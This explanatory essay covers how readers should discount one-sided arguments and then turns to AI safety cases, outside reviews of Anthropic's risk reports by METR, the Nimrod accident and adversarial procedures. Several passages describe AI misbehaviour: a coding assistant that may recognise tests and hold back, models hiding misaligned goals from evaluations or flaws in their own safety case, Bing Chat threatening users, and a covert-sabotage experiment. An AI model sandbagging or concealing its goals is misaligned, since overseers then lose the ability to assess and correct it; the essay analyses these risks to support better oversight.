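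P(claim | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

Suppose a famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener should trust the geologist far more. But if both give full technical arguments that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage. A speaker's motives also become irrelevant once the listener has the full argument and has checked it.

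Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority. An expert is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, which a listener can't discover by checking the evidence for it. Some steps in an argument also rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. An effort gap matters for the same two reasons. People who search for evidence on only one side may never find the counterevidence, and a reader who can't judge a step can't tell whether it is sound or merely the most persuasive of many versions.

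A small model shows how good the checking has to be. Suppose a true claim always yields an argument that passes the reader's check, while each attempt to argue for a false claim passes with probability ε. If the author makes n independent attempts and shows one that passes, its likelihood ratio is:

1 ÷ [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

| Chance that a flawed argument passes (ε) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
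|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10.5 |
| 0 (a fully checked proof) | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The discount depends mainly on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that the reader misses a flaw. If she sees the best of 100 attempts and misses one flaw in 100, she learns almost nothing from the argument. If she misses only one flaw in 10,000, the same argument supports its conclusion by 100 to 1. When she can check the argument more reliably, doing so is more useful than better estimating the number of attempts.

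### Why arguments about AI risk are only partly checkable

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard statement, with premises and a conclusion, of the case that advanced AI will destroy humanity. Rob Bensinger replied in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. He wrote that people who expect ruin have updated on many lines of evidence, rather than on "a crisp deductive argument", and that the lines that mattered most differ from person to person.

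He nevertheless set out five premises about AI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. The first is that, unless there are breakthroughs in making AI safe, such systems will want to kill everyone if they understand their situation and do not value human survival. The second is that they will not value it by default. The third is that early versions will be capable enough to succeed unless breakthroughs or global coordination prevent it. The fourth is that, if neither is likely to come in time, the first three premises make it very likely that early systems will kill everyone. The fifth is that neither is likely to come in time.

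Anyone can check that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises themselves are harder to check. The last premise is a forecast about research and politics. Bensinger quotes Soares, who expects making such systems safe to be hard mainly because of his experience working on the problem. A reader could test that judgement only by doing similar work for years. Many sceptical arguments have the same weakness, since the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon is also a forecast that rests on technical judgement.

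Some parts of the dispute are much easier to check than others. A reader can look up what a bill requires, and a researcher can often rerun an experiment on a model's behaviour. An observer who discounts everything from one side equally will underrate some of its best evidence along with discounting the parts that deserve suspicion.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

A reader who is bad at checking arguments might decide to stop trusting her own judgement of them altogether. Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defended this policy for subjects a person does not know well. A friend had complained to him that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning they would not accept a conclusion even when they had a valid argument for it. Alexander thought this reluctance protects most people.

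Alexander's main example was Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radical revision of ancient history. Alexander found Velikovsky's case convincing, then found the critics' rebuttal just as convincing, then Velikovsky's reply to the critics, and so on. He concluded that in a field he did not know, false arguments could sound as good to him as true ones. Being convinced therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and he was better off keeping his earlier view or accepting that of mainstream scholars.

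In the model above, this is the right policy for a reader with a large ε. If she misses the flaw in half of all flawed arguments, the best of ten attempts has a ratio of 1.001. But this policy differs from correcting for an effort gap, because she should ignore skilful arguments on both sides, however much work each side did.

Someone who follows the policy cannot learn from an argument that the mainstream is wrong. Alexander was glad that some people do not follow it, since they are the ones who discover such errors. The policy also gives little guidance on AI risk, where experts disagree so widely that there is no settled view to defer to.

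Nuño Sempere, who had argued that selection effects favour the case for AI risk, worried that he had discounted that case too heavily. He was unsure whether he could still update on other people's arguments about AI risk. He listed other ways to learn, such as making predictions about AI progress to see which assumptions worked best, experimenting with current models, and deferring to a few people he trusted for independent reasons. None of these requires him to trust an advocate's choice of arguments, although he could still favour people who already agree with him when choosing whom to trust.

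### Counting arguments

True claims tend to attract more and better arguments than false ones, so one side may have argued more because it is right. A large literature supports a claim only if it would probably have been smaller had the claim been false. Suppose 80% of true claims of some kind attract a large literature, but only 40% of false ones do. Finding a large literature then doubles the odds that the claim is true. If a company would pay for a large literature whether or not the claim was true, the literature's size isn't evidence either way.

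The debate over evolution is a good test of any discounting rule, because we know which side is right. Biologists have produced vastly more work than creationists. A reader who marked down each side's case in proportion to the effort behind it would wrongly move towards creationism.

The discount fails here because biologists did most of that work to explain living things, and would have published it whatever it implied about evolution. A biologist who found strong evidence against evolution could become famous for it. Organisations have also paid people for decades to argue for creationism, and their best arguments remain poor. The discount should depend on how many attempts people made to support a conclusion they had already settled on, and creationists may well have made more such attempts for each piece of evidence they have.

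In a discussion that Sempere quoted, the forecaster who raised this example suggested two better signs than the balance of arguments. One is whether people move towards a side as they become better informed, although this can mislead when doubters stop reading early. The other is whether one side's supporters generally seem to reason better. The forecaster placed AI risk somewhere between evolutionary biology and outright crankery, at a point where selection is a significant concern, but conceded that such suspicion would also fall on new scientific theories that later turn out to be right.

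Sempere remarked that Bensinger had a paid communications job at MIRI, while nobody was paid to argue the opposite case at a sceptical institute. Bensinger raised a related objection in the comments under Sempere's post, pointing to a list he had published of reasons to worry less about AI. Another commenter replied that one list counted for little against everything else MIRI had written.

Bensinger argued that this way of counting leaves people who think the risk is high with no credible way to say so. If they mostly publish arguments for danger, readers suspect them of hiding the arguments against it, but if they publish equal numbers of each, readers conclude that they don't really believe the danger is so great. He concluded that a count alone cannot justify a discount, which has to rest on a model of the arguers, including what they wanted and what they would have said if the evidence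 had been different.

MIRI's founders originally wanted to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, so they had a reason to think it important but no obvious reason to think it frightening. Yudkowsky came to see it as frightening within the first few years. According to Bensinger, the investor Peter Thiel, MIRI's first large donor, later stopped supporting it because he found its staff too gloomy. If this history is right, money does not explain the original change of view. The history is weaker evidence about people who joined later, after MIRI had become known for thinking AI dangerous.

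Sempere replied that he was not accusing anyone of withholding arguments. He thought the bias might lie in the group rather than in any individual. Medieval theologians wrote many proofs of God's existence, which can be explained without a conspiracy. Bensinger's list makes it less likely that he hides his own doubts, but it does not show who never took up the subject. A good model of the arguers has to account for both the doubts people hide and the people who never joined the debate.

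### False balance and manufactured doubt

People with a weak case can exploit readers who want to be fair to the quieter side. Suppose independent researchers publish all fifteen of their studies on whether a product is harmful. Twelve studies favour harm by 2 to 1 each and three favour no harm by the same ratio, so together they favour harm by 512 to 1. A reader who tries to be balanced by considering only three studies from each side ends at 1 to 1. Her correction is a mistake because the researchers left no studies out, and the manufacturer gains if she can be persuaded that fairness requires it.

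*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Each industry promoted biased science that cast doubt on the danger, then argued in the media that there was too little evidence to act. An industry could succeed without winning the argument, as long as the public believed that a serious argument was still going on.

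Casper and colleagues show how familiar this sounds by printing three quotations with the subject removed, which makes them hard to tell apart. One comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and another from a 1990 paper against climate action. The third comes from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, partly because of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

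But the resemblance is weak evidence about AI, because people can honestly say the evidence is too uncertain to justify drastic action, and sometimes they are right. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based AI policy as a single camp. A better test is whether the people asking for more evidence also help others collect it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how tobacco companies' suppression of independent research limited consumers' choices, undermined stronger state policies and led to expensive litigation. A careful observer at the time should have expected the missing evidence to show more harm. Correcting for that would have made her more confident that tobacco was harmful, whereas giving both sides equal weight would have made her less confident.

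Something similar may apply to AI. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers could not learn from them. Casper and colleagues want regulators to start by making AI risks easier to identify and study, because a strict demand for evidence favours whoever controls access to it.

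An industry can also overwhelm people with information, and then it is right to discount its arguments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) summarises earlier work on "information capture", in which companies use the volume and technical complexity of what they submit to gain control over regulators' decisions. According to that work, AI firms follow the example of tobacco and fossil fuel companies by concentrating control of data and computing power, funding academic research and sponsoring academic events. A regulator would be misled by treating a thousand pages from such a company as a thousand pages of independent evidence, or by treating the company as the underdog because more people argue against it.

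### Discounting twice

Even a justified discount does harm if people apply it more than once. Suppose a researcher estimates a 40% risk of catastrophe after allowing for her community's one-sided search for arguments. A journalist remembers that her community is one-sided and tells readers that 20% is more reasonable. An official halves the journalist's figure for the same reason and reports 10% to a minister, who halves it again. The minister ends at 5%, although the researcher's 40% already included the discount.

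In a comment on Sempere's post, someone who worked at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, described how this mistake might arise in practice. The commenter found the arguments of knowledgeable, worried people persuasive and arrived at a fairly high probability, but then lowered it to about 5% because of concerns like Sempere's. The commenter called this deferring "at a discount" and pointed out that many people's estimates already included such a discount. Anyone who lowered one of those estimates again after reading Sempere's post would count the same concern twice.

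Another reader asked why the figure was 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000, and suspected that people say 5% when they mean they can't rule something out. An informal discount has no natural stopping point, so it is easy to keep discounting until the answer feels comfortable.

Listeners who discount predictably also give speakers a reason to exaggerate. If listeners halve every estimate, a researcher who believes the risk is 20% has to announce 40% to make them believe 20%. An honest colleague who announces 20% persuades them of only 10%. Nobody who believes the risk is above 50% can convey that, because they would have to announce more than 100%.

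More sophisticated listeners do not solve the problem. Suppose that among the researchers who announce 40%, half believe it and half believe 20% but double it. Listeners who know this should settle on 30%, which is ten points higher than the exaggerators believe and ten points lower than the honest researchers believe. This rewards exaggeration, and as more people exaggerate, listeners will need a larger discount.

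The commenter from 80,000 Hours suspected that discounting creates this incentive in the San Francisco Bay Area. A reply agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign that people act on it. Bensinger thought that MIRI had understated its worries more often than it had overstated them, though he is not a neutral judge. Comparing researchers' public statements with their answers to anonymous surveys would be a better test.

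### Can anyone do the full calculation?

The more careful calculation that these difficulties seem to call for is not always possible. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky recommended updating on a speaker's choice to say something as well as on what he said. The AI researcher Abram Demski showed that this can be impossible even when the speaker is honest and each next remark is easy to predict.

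Demski proved that no computer program can compute the beliefs of a listener who meets three conditions. For each list of statements that a program could produce, she gives some probability to the speaker eventually making those statements. She trusts him never to say anything false, although he may leave things out. And she never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1.

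To judge what the speaker has just said, she may need to know everything he is going to say. For example, she must consider the possibility that he will slowly recite every provable statement of arithmetic. She can keep up with him, because he takes as long as he needs to prove each one. But he never says anything false, so when she considers this possibility, she must already be certain that every statement he will eventually make is true and that its negation is false. A program that did this could separate all the provable statements of arithmetic from all the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can.

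A later post, *the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023), tries to apply the result to a practical case. A reader hears from two opposing camps, each with some reliable and some unreliable sources, and does not know which are which. If she comes to believe one camp, most of its sources will seem trustworthy and most of the other camp's will not. The post asserts that no one can maintain rational opinions in this position, because it is so hard to tell when the accumulated evidence justifies switching camps.

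Commenters were unconvinced. One asked for a mathematical definition of the problem and a proof. Others pointed out that a reader can study how particular news outlets work, read court rulings and scientific papers directly, and wait for the facts to become clearer. Demski's result concerns perfect calculation in the worst case, so it does not rule out useful approximations. But it means a reader cannot derive her discount from an exact formula. She has to choose a simplified model of the speaker, and her choice may depend on which side she already trusts.

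### When a discount is justified

A discount is justified when the reader cannot check an argument well enough to rule out that it is persuasive only by chance, and has a specific reason to think that people would have kept arguing for its conclusion even if it were false. Paid advocacy is one such reason, and so is a community that doubters tend to leave. A large number of essays is not such a reason, especially if their authors were free to reach the opposite conclusion and would have benefited from doing so.

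The reader should apply the discount to the argument itself, before combining it with other evidence. If she is using someone's overall estimate instead, she should first check whether that person has already corrected for selection. She should also hesitate to treat a good argument as evidence against its own conclusion, unless she has good evidence of a very long search through separate ideas.

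For the long-form case for AI catastrophe, this means discounting forecasts and appeals to experience more than repeatable experiments. The same larger discount applies to a company's assurance that its next model needs no new rules, even if the reader has seen only one such assurance and a hundred essays on the other side.

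## What if a developer writes the case that its own AI is safe?

A safety case makes a company's assurances easier to examine because critics can point to the exact step they reject. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that the case must argue for an outcome, that the system is safe enough. Showing that the developer followed a standard or ran the latest tests is not sufficient.

The method is much older than modern AI. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

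### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A developer writing a safety case starts with a top claim and splits it into sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support directly. A defeater is a specific reason why a step might fail, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence for the claim. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but gives a reason why the claim doesn't follow.

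This invented case is loosely modelled on *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks. A developer wants to release a coding assistant. The developer's top claim is that the release will not noticeably help unskilled people break into company networks.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot carry out the hard steps of an attack by itself | It failed all 40 practice attacks | Undermining: it may have recognised the tests and held back |
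| It cannot guide a novice through those steps either | Ten novices who used it did no better than ten who did not | Undercutting: a trial this small could easily miss a moderate benefit |
| Customers cannot make it more capable after release | The model runs only on the developer's servers | Rebutting: a customer has already connected it to hacking tools and completed an attack |

The developer has to answer each defeater. It could repeat the practice attacks with a copy of the assistant trained to try as hard as possible, run the trial again with 200 novices, and block connections to hacking tools. If the retrained copy succeeds in the attacks, the first sub-claim is false, and the developer needs a different argument, perhaps that its safeguards would stop an attacker.

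All three sub-claims have to hold, so small doubts about each one add up. The combined doubt is hard to estimate because the steps of a real safety case are rarely independent, and a study published by NASA (2016) questions attempts to calculate confidence in safety arguments.

### The developer's head start

The developer chooses the top claim, designs the tests and keeps the records. It also earns money if the conclusion is "safe". Its staff may have worked on the system for a year or more before an outsider sees anything.

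Reviewers have far less time than the developer. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did an assessment at Anthropic with unusually deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The staff time adds up to roughly half a year's work for one person.

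A written case also directs the reviewer's attention, because it is much easier to test a step in the case than to notice that one is missing. Someone reviewing the coding assistant could spend all her time on the 40 practice attacks and never ask whether contractors use a version without safeguards.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had produced it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

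They had worked on it for nearly four years, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

A long record without accidents is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. After 1,000 flights without a fire, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of one is below about 1 in 330 per flight. Flights made before a modification also provide little evidence about any danger it adds. Haddon-Cave traced the fire risk to a hot-air duct and to a modification for refuelling in mid-air. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces his finding that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would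 have identified these risks and avoided the loss.

In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the military's system had created a culture of "paper safety" that undermined real safety. The faults he listed included routine outsourcing to industry, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. He had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind the people writing them to find and manage risks.

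### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the method as well as in careless use of it. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that engineers trying to show that a system is safe will look for different evidence than engineers trying to show that it is unsafe, and will interpret evidence differently. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies, and notes that these problems resemble those Haddon-Cave found.

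An author who starts with the top claim "this system is safe" is in much the same position as Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who writes his conclusion first. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further than Leveson, citing research showing that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

Practitioners accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins regard the risk of confirmation bias as a credible concern. They reject objections that assume engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, since engineers can start during design, while changes are still easy to make. They also point out that people could ask the same hard questions about any other safety activity, but they don't treat the benefits of safety cases as proven.

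Other engineers doubt that confirmation bias explains much. A participant in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), an email discussion among safety specialists, objected to Leveson's use of the term. He also warned against inferring that a system is dangerous because the argument for its safety has many flaws, since many such systems turn out to be acceptably safe. According to another message in the discussion, companies present the same cases for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators that require safety cases, and assessors seem to work the same way under both systems.

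That last observation concerns assessors, while Leveson's criticism applies mainly to authors. A fair assessor can still see only the evidence that a biased author collected. The Nimrod doesn't settle the dispute either, because critics can point to an expensive safety case that began by assuming the aircraft was safe, and defenders can point to Haddon-Cave's finding that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Both sides can support requiring someone to look for reasons the system might be dangerous.

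### Removing doubts one at a time

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes eliminative argumentation, a way to build confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and then removing them. Assurance cases are a broader category that includes safety cases. The writer adds each doubt, called a defeater, to the argument next to the step it calls into question, then resolves it with further reasoning or new evidence. Unresolved doubts stay visible in the argument.

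If the coding assistant's safety case lists ten defeaters and resolves seven, that doesn't imply a 70% chance of safety, because a single remaining defeater can be fatal to the case. Scoring a case by the share of defeaters resolved can also penalize a thorough search. A developer who lists three easy defeaters and resolves them all scores 100%, while one who searches hard, finds ten and resolves eight scores 80%.

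A search that finds no flaws is stronger evidence of safety if it was likely to find a flaw that existed. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of having a serious flaw. If the search would catch the flaw only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to 18%. If it would catch the flaw 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. Reviewers can estimate the search's catch rate by planting known flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds.

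Language models may reduce the effort of finding defeaters, and *CoDefeater* (2024) explores using them to suggest ones that human authors have overlooked. This should help most with common oversights. The model under review is a less reliable critic of its own safety case, because it may miss the same flaws as its developer or, in the worst case, have a reason to hide one.

### Writing the opposing case

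*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming the method, asks authors to search for defeaters by writing counterclaims, which state the opposite of one claim in the argument, and countercases, which are complete arguments against the top claim. It also recommends measuring how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim.

If the coding assistant cannot carry out attacks, it is almost certain to fail all 40 practice attacks. The obvious counterclaim is that it can carry them out but recognised the tests and held back. If there is a 50% chance of 40 failures under the counterclaim, the likelihood ratio favours the developer's claim by only about 2 to 1. An author who never writes down the counterclaim could easily treat the 40 failures as overwhelming evidence.

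A developer that writes both the safety case and the countercase has little reason to make the countercase strong. It can fix this by paying a separate team to write the second document, as long as the team's income does not depend on the product's release. The team should earn credit for finding serious objections to the safety case, and the people who decide on the release should have to answer any that remain unresolved. Appointing an independent adviser is not enough, since QinetiQ had that role for the safety case of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft and the case still went badly wrong. The next section covers whether opposing advocates help judges in general.

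The same question of incentives applies to outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any they hold. It allows other staff to hold equity because many experts on advanced AI do. It also suggests that if companies pay their auditors directly, publishing the terms of the audit may improve the audit's quality.

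### Seeing the failed tests

A good opposing team still needs the developer's records. Suppose a safe system passes a certain kind of test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes it 30% of the time. The developer runs five such tests, which we assume are independent. What a reviewer should conclude depends heavily on which results she sees:

| What the reviewer knows | Likelihood ratio for "safe" |
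|---|---|
| The developer ran one test, and the system passed | 3.2 |
| The developer ran five tests and shows one pass, as it would whenever there was one | 1.2 |
| The system passed all five | about 320 |
| The system passed four and failed one | about 7 |
| The system passed two and failed three | about 1 in 270 |

The passed test in the second row is nearly worthless as evidence, because any selected argument is weaker when the number of attempts is hidden. Full access can help an honest developer, since a reviewer who sees all five results may be more confident in the system than the best result alone could make her, even if the system failed one of the tests.

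To get these benefits, the reviewer needs a record of every test the developer started, including those it abandoned. The developer should enter each test in the record before running it, since otherwise it could leave out an embarrassing result and present the rest as the full record. The reviewer also needs to know why a test failed, because a broken test environment can make a dangerous model look incapable or a safe one look worse than it is.

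### Risk reports from AI developers

Anthropic now publishes documents that closely resemble safety cases. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The assessment rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and four sub-claims support this with evidence such as experience with earlier models. The report also lists limitations, which work as unresolved defeaters. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. In one section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment.

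METR has reviewed several of these documents. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning for three of Anthropic's four main claims. It was unsure about one of them, the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

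Anthropic's main evidence that the model had limited ability to act on its own was a small survey of employees. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. Employees also have a stake in the answer, although they know the model better than almost anyone.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is the same kind of evidence as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, though it covers a much shorter period and METR said openly that it relied on it. Uneventful use is reassuring about frequent failures, but much less so about a model that would misbehave only when it had a rare opportunity to do serious damage.

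Private access also allowed METR to learn of two problems that the report did not mention. Anthropic told METR that an automated scan for dangerous incentives had failed to run on 4% of the model's training environments, and that a basic human check had found those no more worrying than the rest. It also disclosed flaws in an experiment on covert sabotage, which meant that the model was probably less capable than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

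Even a careful reviewer can miss a danger that the author left out. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap and Anthropic's later correction. The company has since raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from "very low" to low. The change is small, but the original error resembled one in the Nimrod case because nobody had listed the hazard.

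### How much can outside reviewers see?

Reviewers' access varies greatly. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic deployed it in September 2026. METR otherwise relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR then approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

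In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company proposes instead that outsiders see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

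The eleven-week assessment shows the limits of this arrangement. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could speed up other developers. That may well be true, in which case publishing them could increase the danger, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement without the means to check its reasoning.

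In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version, which METR saw, put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

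According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It still depends on their cooperation, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making its models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

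In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for providing non-public information, and says the process gave it more editorial independence than earlier ones had. But the most detailed public criticism concerns Anthropic, largely because it published its arguments and let METR publish replies. Companies with fewer published faults are therefore not necessarily safer.

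### Illinois's audits from 2028

All of these reviews were voluntary. Illinois has become the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 7 July 2026 and that it applies to frontier-model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Advocates had wanted similar audits in California and New York, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that both states dropped the requirement from their final laws.

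Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the developer hires the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

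Law firms differ in how they describe what the audit covers. Crowell & Moring writes that auditors will examine the risks of models and the measures against them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit that checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. On the narrower reading, an auditor could confirm that a company followed all its procedures without judging whether its model is dangerous. Haddon-Cave listed such audits among the faults of the system that passed the Nimrod.

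## Do judges decide better when both sides have equal advocates?

An auditor examines a case that one side has written, while many courts hear an advocate for each side before a neutral judge decides. Economists call this use of opposing advocates the adversarial procedure. In the inquisitorial procedure, a neutral investigator gathers the evidence instead. Economic theory describes when opposed advocates should lead a judge to the truth, and AI researchers have tested the idea with language models as the advocates.

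### Advocates who can hide facts but not invent them

In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed what a judge can learn from interested parties who may withhold facts but cannot lie. They found that the judge can learn the truth if sceptical enough or if the parties compete.

Suppose every restaurant in a town has a hygiene grade from 0 to 5 and can choose whether to display it. Restaurants with a 5 display it. Customers then infer that a restaurant showing no grade has at most a 4, so restaurants with a 4 gain by displaying theirs, and so on down the scale. Eventually only restaurants with a 0 show nothing, and a customer who assumes the worst about a missing grade knows every restaurant's grade. This works because customers know what each restaurant could have shown, just as a listener who knows there were ten signs can see through the clever arguer.

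Competition between advocates can help a less shrewd judge. Suppose a buyer and a seller disagree about how much of a shipment arrived damaged. Both know that it was 50%, and either can prove it. If the judge thinks it was 30%, the buyer gains by proving the truth, and if she thinks it was 70%, the seller does. Any mistaken belief gives one of them a reason to correct it, so the judge ends up at 50% even if she simply believes the last thing proved to her.

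The result holds only if both parties know the facts and can prove them easily. It also fails when neither party wants to reveal a fact. A company selling an AI model and a campaigner warning about it may both gain if people think the model is unusually powerful, in which case neither has a reason to publish evidence that it isn't.

### Paying people to look

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) studies how to get people to search for facts when an employer can reward them only for the final decision, not directly for thorough work.

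Suppose a town could widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence in favour of widening costs $240 and succeeds 40% of the time, and the same is true for narrowing. If both searches succeed, or neither does, the town should leave the road alone.

The town could hire one investigator and pay him a bonus whenever it changes the road. Searching one side gives him a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching both raises that to only 48%, because evidence for one side would cancel evidence for the other. The extra 8 points make a second $240 search worthwhile for him only if the bonus is at least $3,000, so the town would pay him $1,440 on average for $480 of work. If he has already found evidence for widening, he also has a reason to stop looking, since anything he finds on the other side will cost him the bonus.

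Suppose the town instead hires one advocate for widening and another for narrowing, and pays each a bonus only if his side wins. Each wins 24% of the time, so a $1,000 bonus is worth $240 on average, which covers the cost of his search. The town gets both searches for $480, a third of the price, because neither advocate damages his own case by working harder. The saving disappears if the town can verify the searches and pay for them directly.

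### When one side knows more

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) found the adversarial procedure strictly better even when a neutral arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which determines who loses when neither side proves its case.

In a simplified example, a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, its supporter can prove it 90% of the time, and if it is false, its opponent can disprove it 50% of the time. When neither produces a proof, the odds are 5 to 1 that the claim is false, because the supporter rarely fails to prove a true claim. An arbitrator who rules against the supporter in such cases is wrong only 5% of the time overall. If she investigated alone, found the truth 70% of the time (the average of 90% and 50%) and otherwise guessed, she would be wrong 15%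 of the time.

In this example, the arbitrator benefits from one side knowing more. If each party could prove its case 70% of the time, silence from both would reveal nothing, and she would again be wrong 15% of the time. In a 1996 draft, Shin likewise attributes the advantage to increasing returns, where each improvement in one party's information helps more than the last. But the arbitrator has to know who is better informed. If she puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, her error rate rises to 25%. By this reasoning, when a developer and its critics both fail to settle whether a model is safe, the doubt should count against the developer, who knows the model better.

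### When one side has a smaller budget

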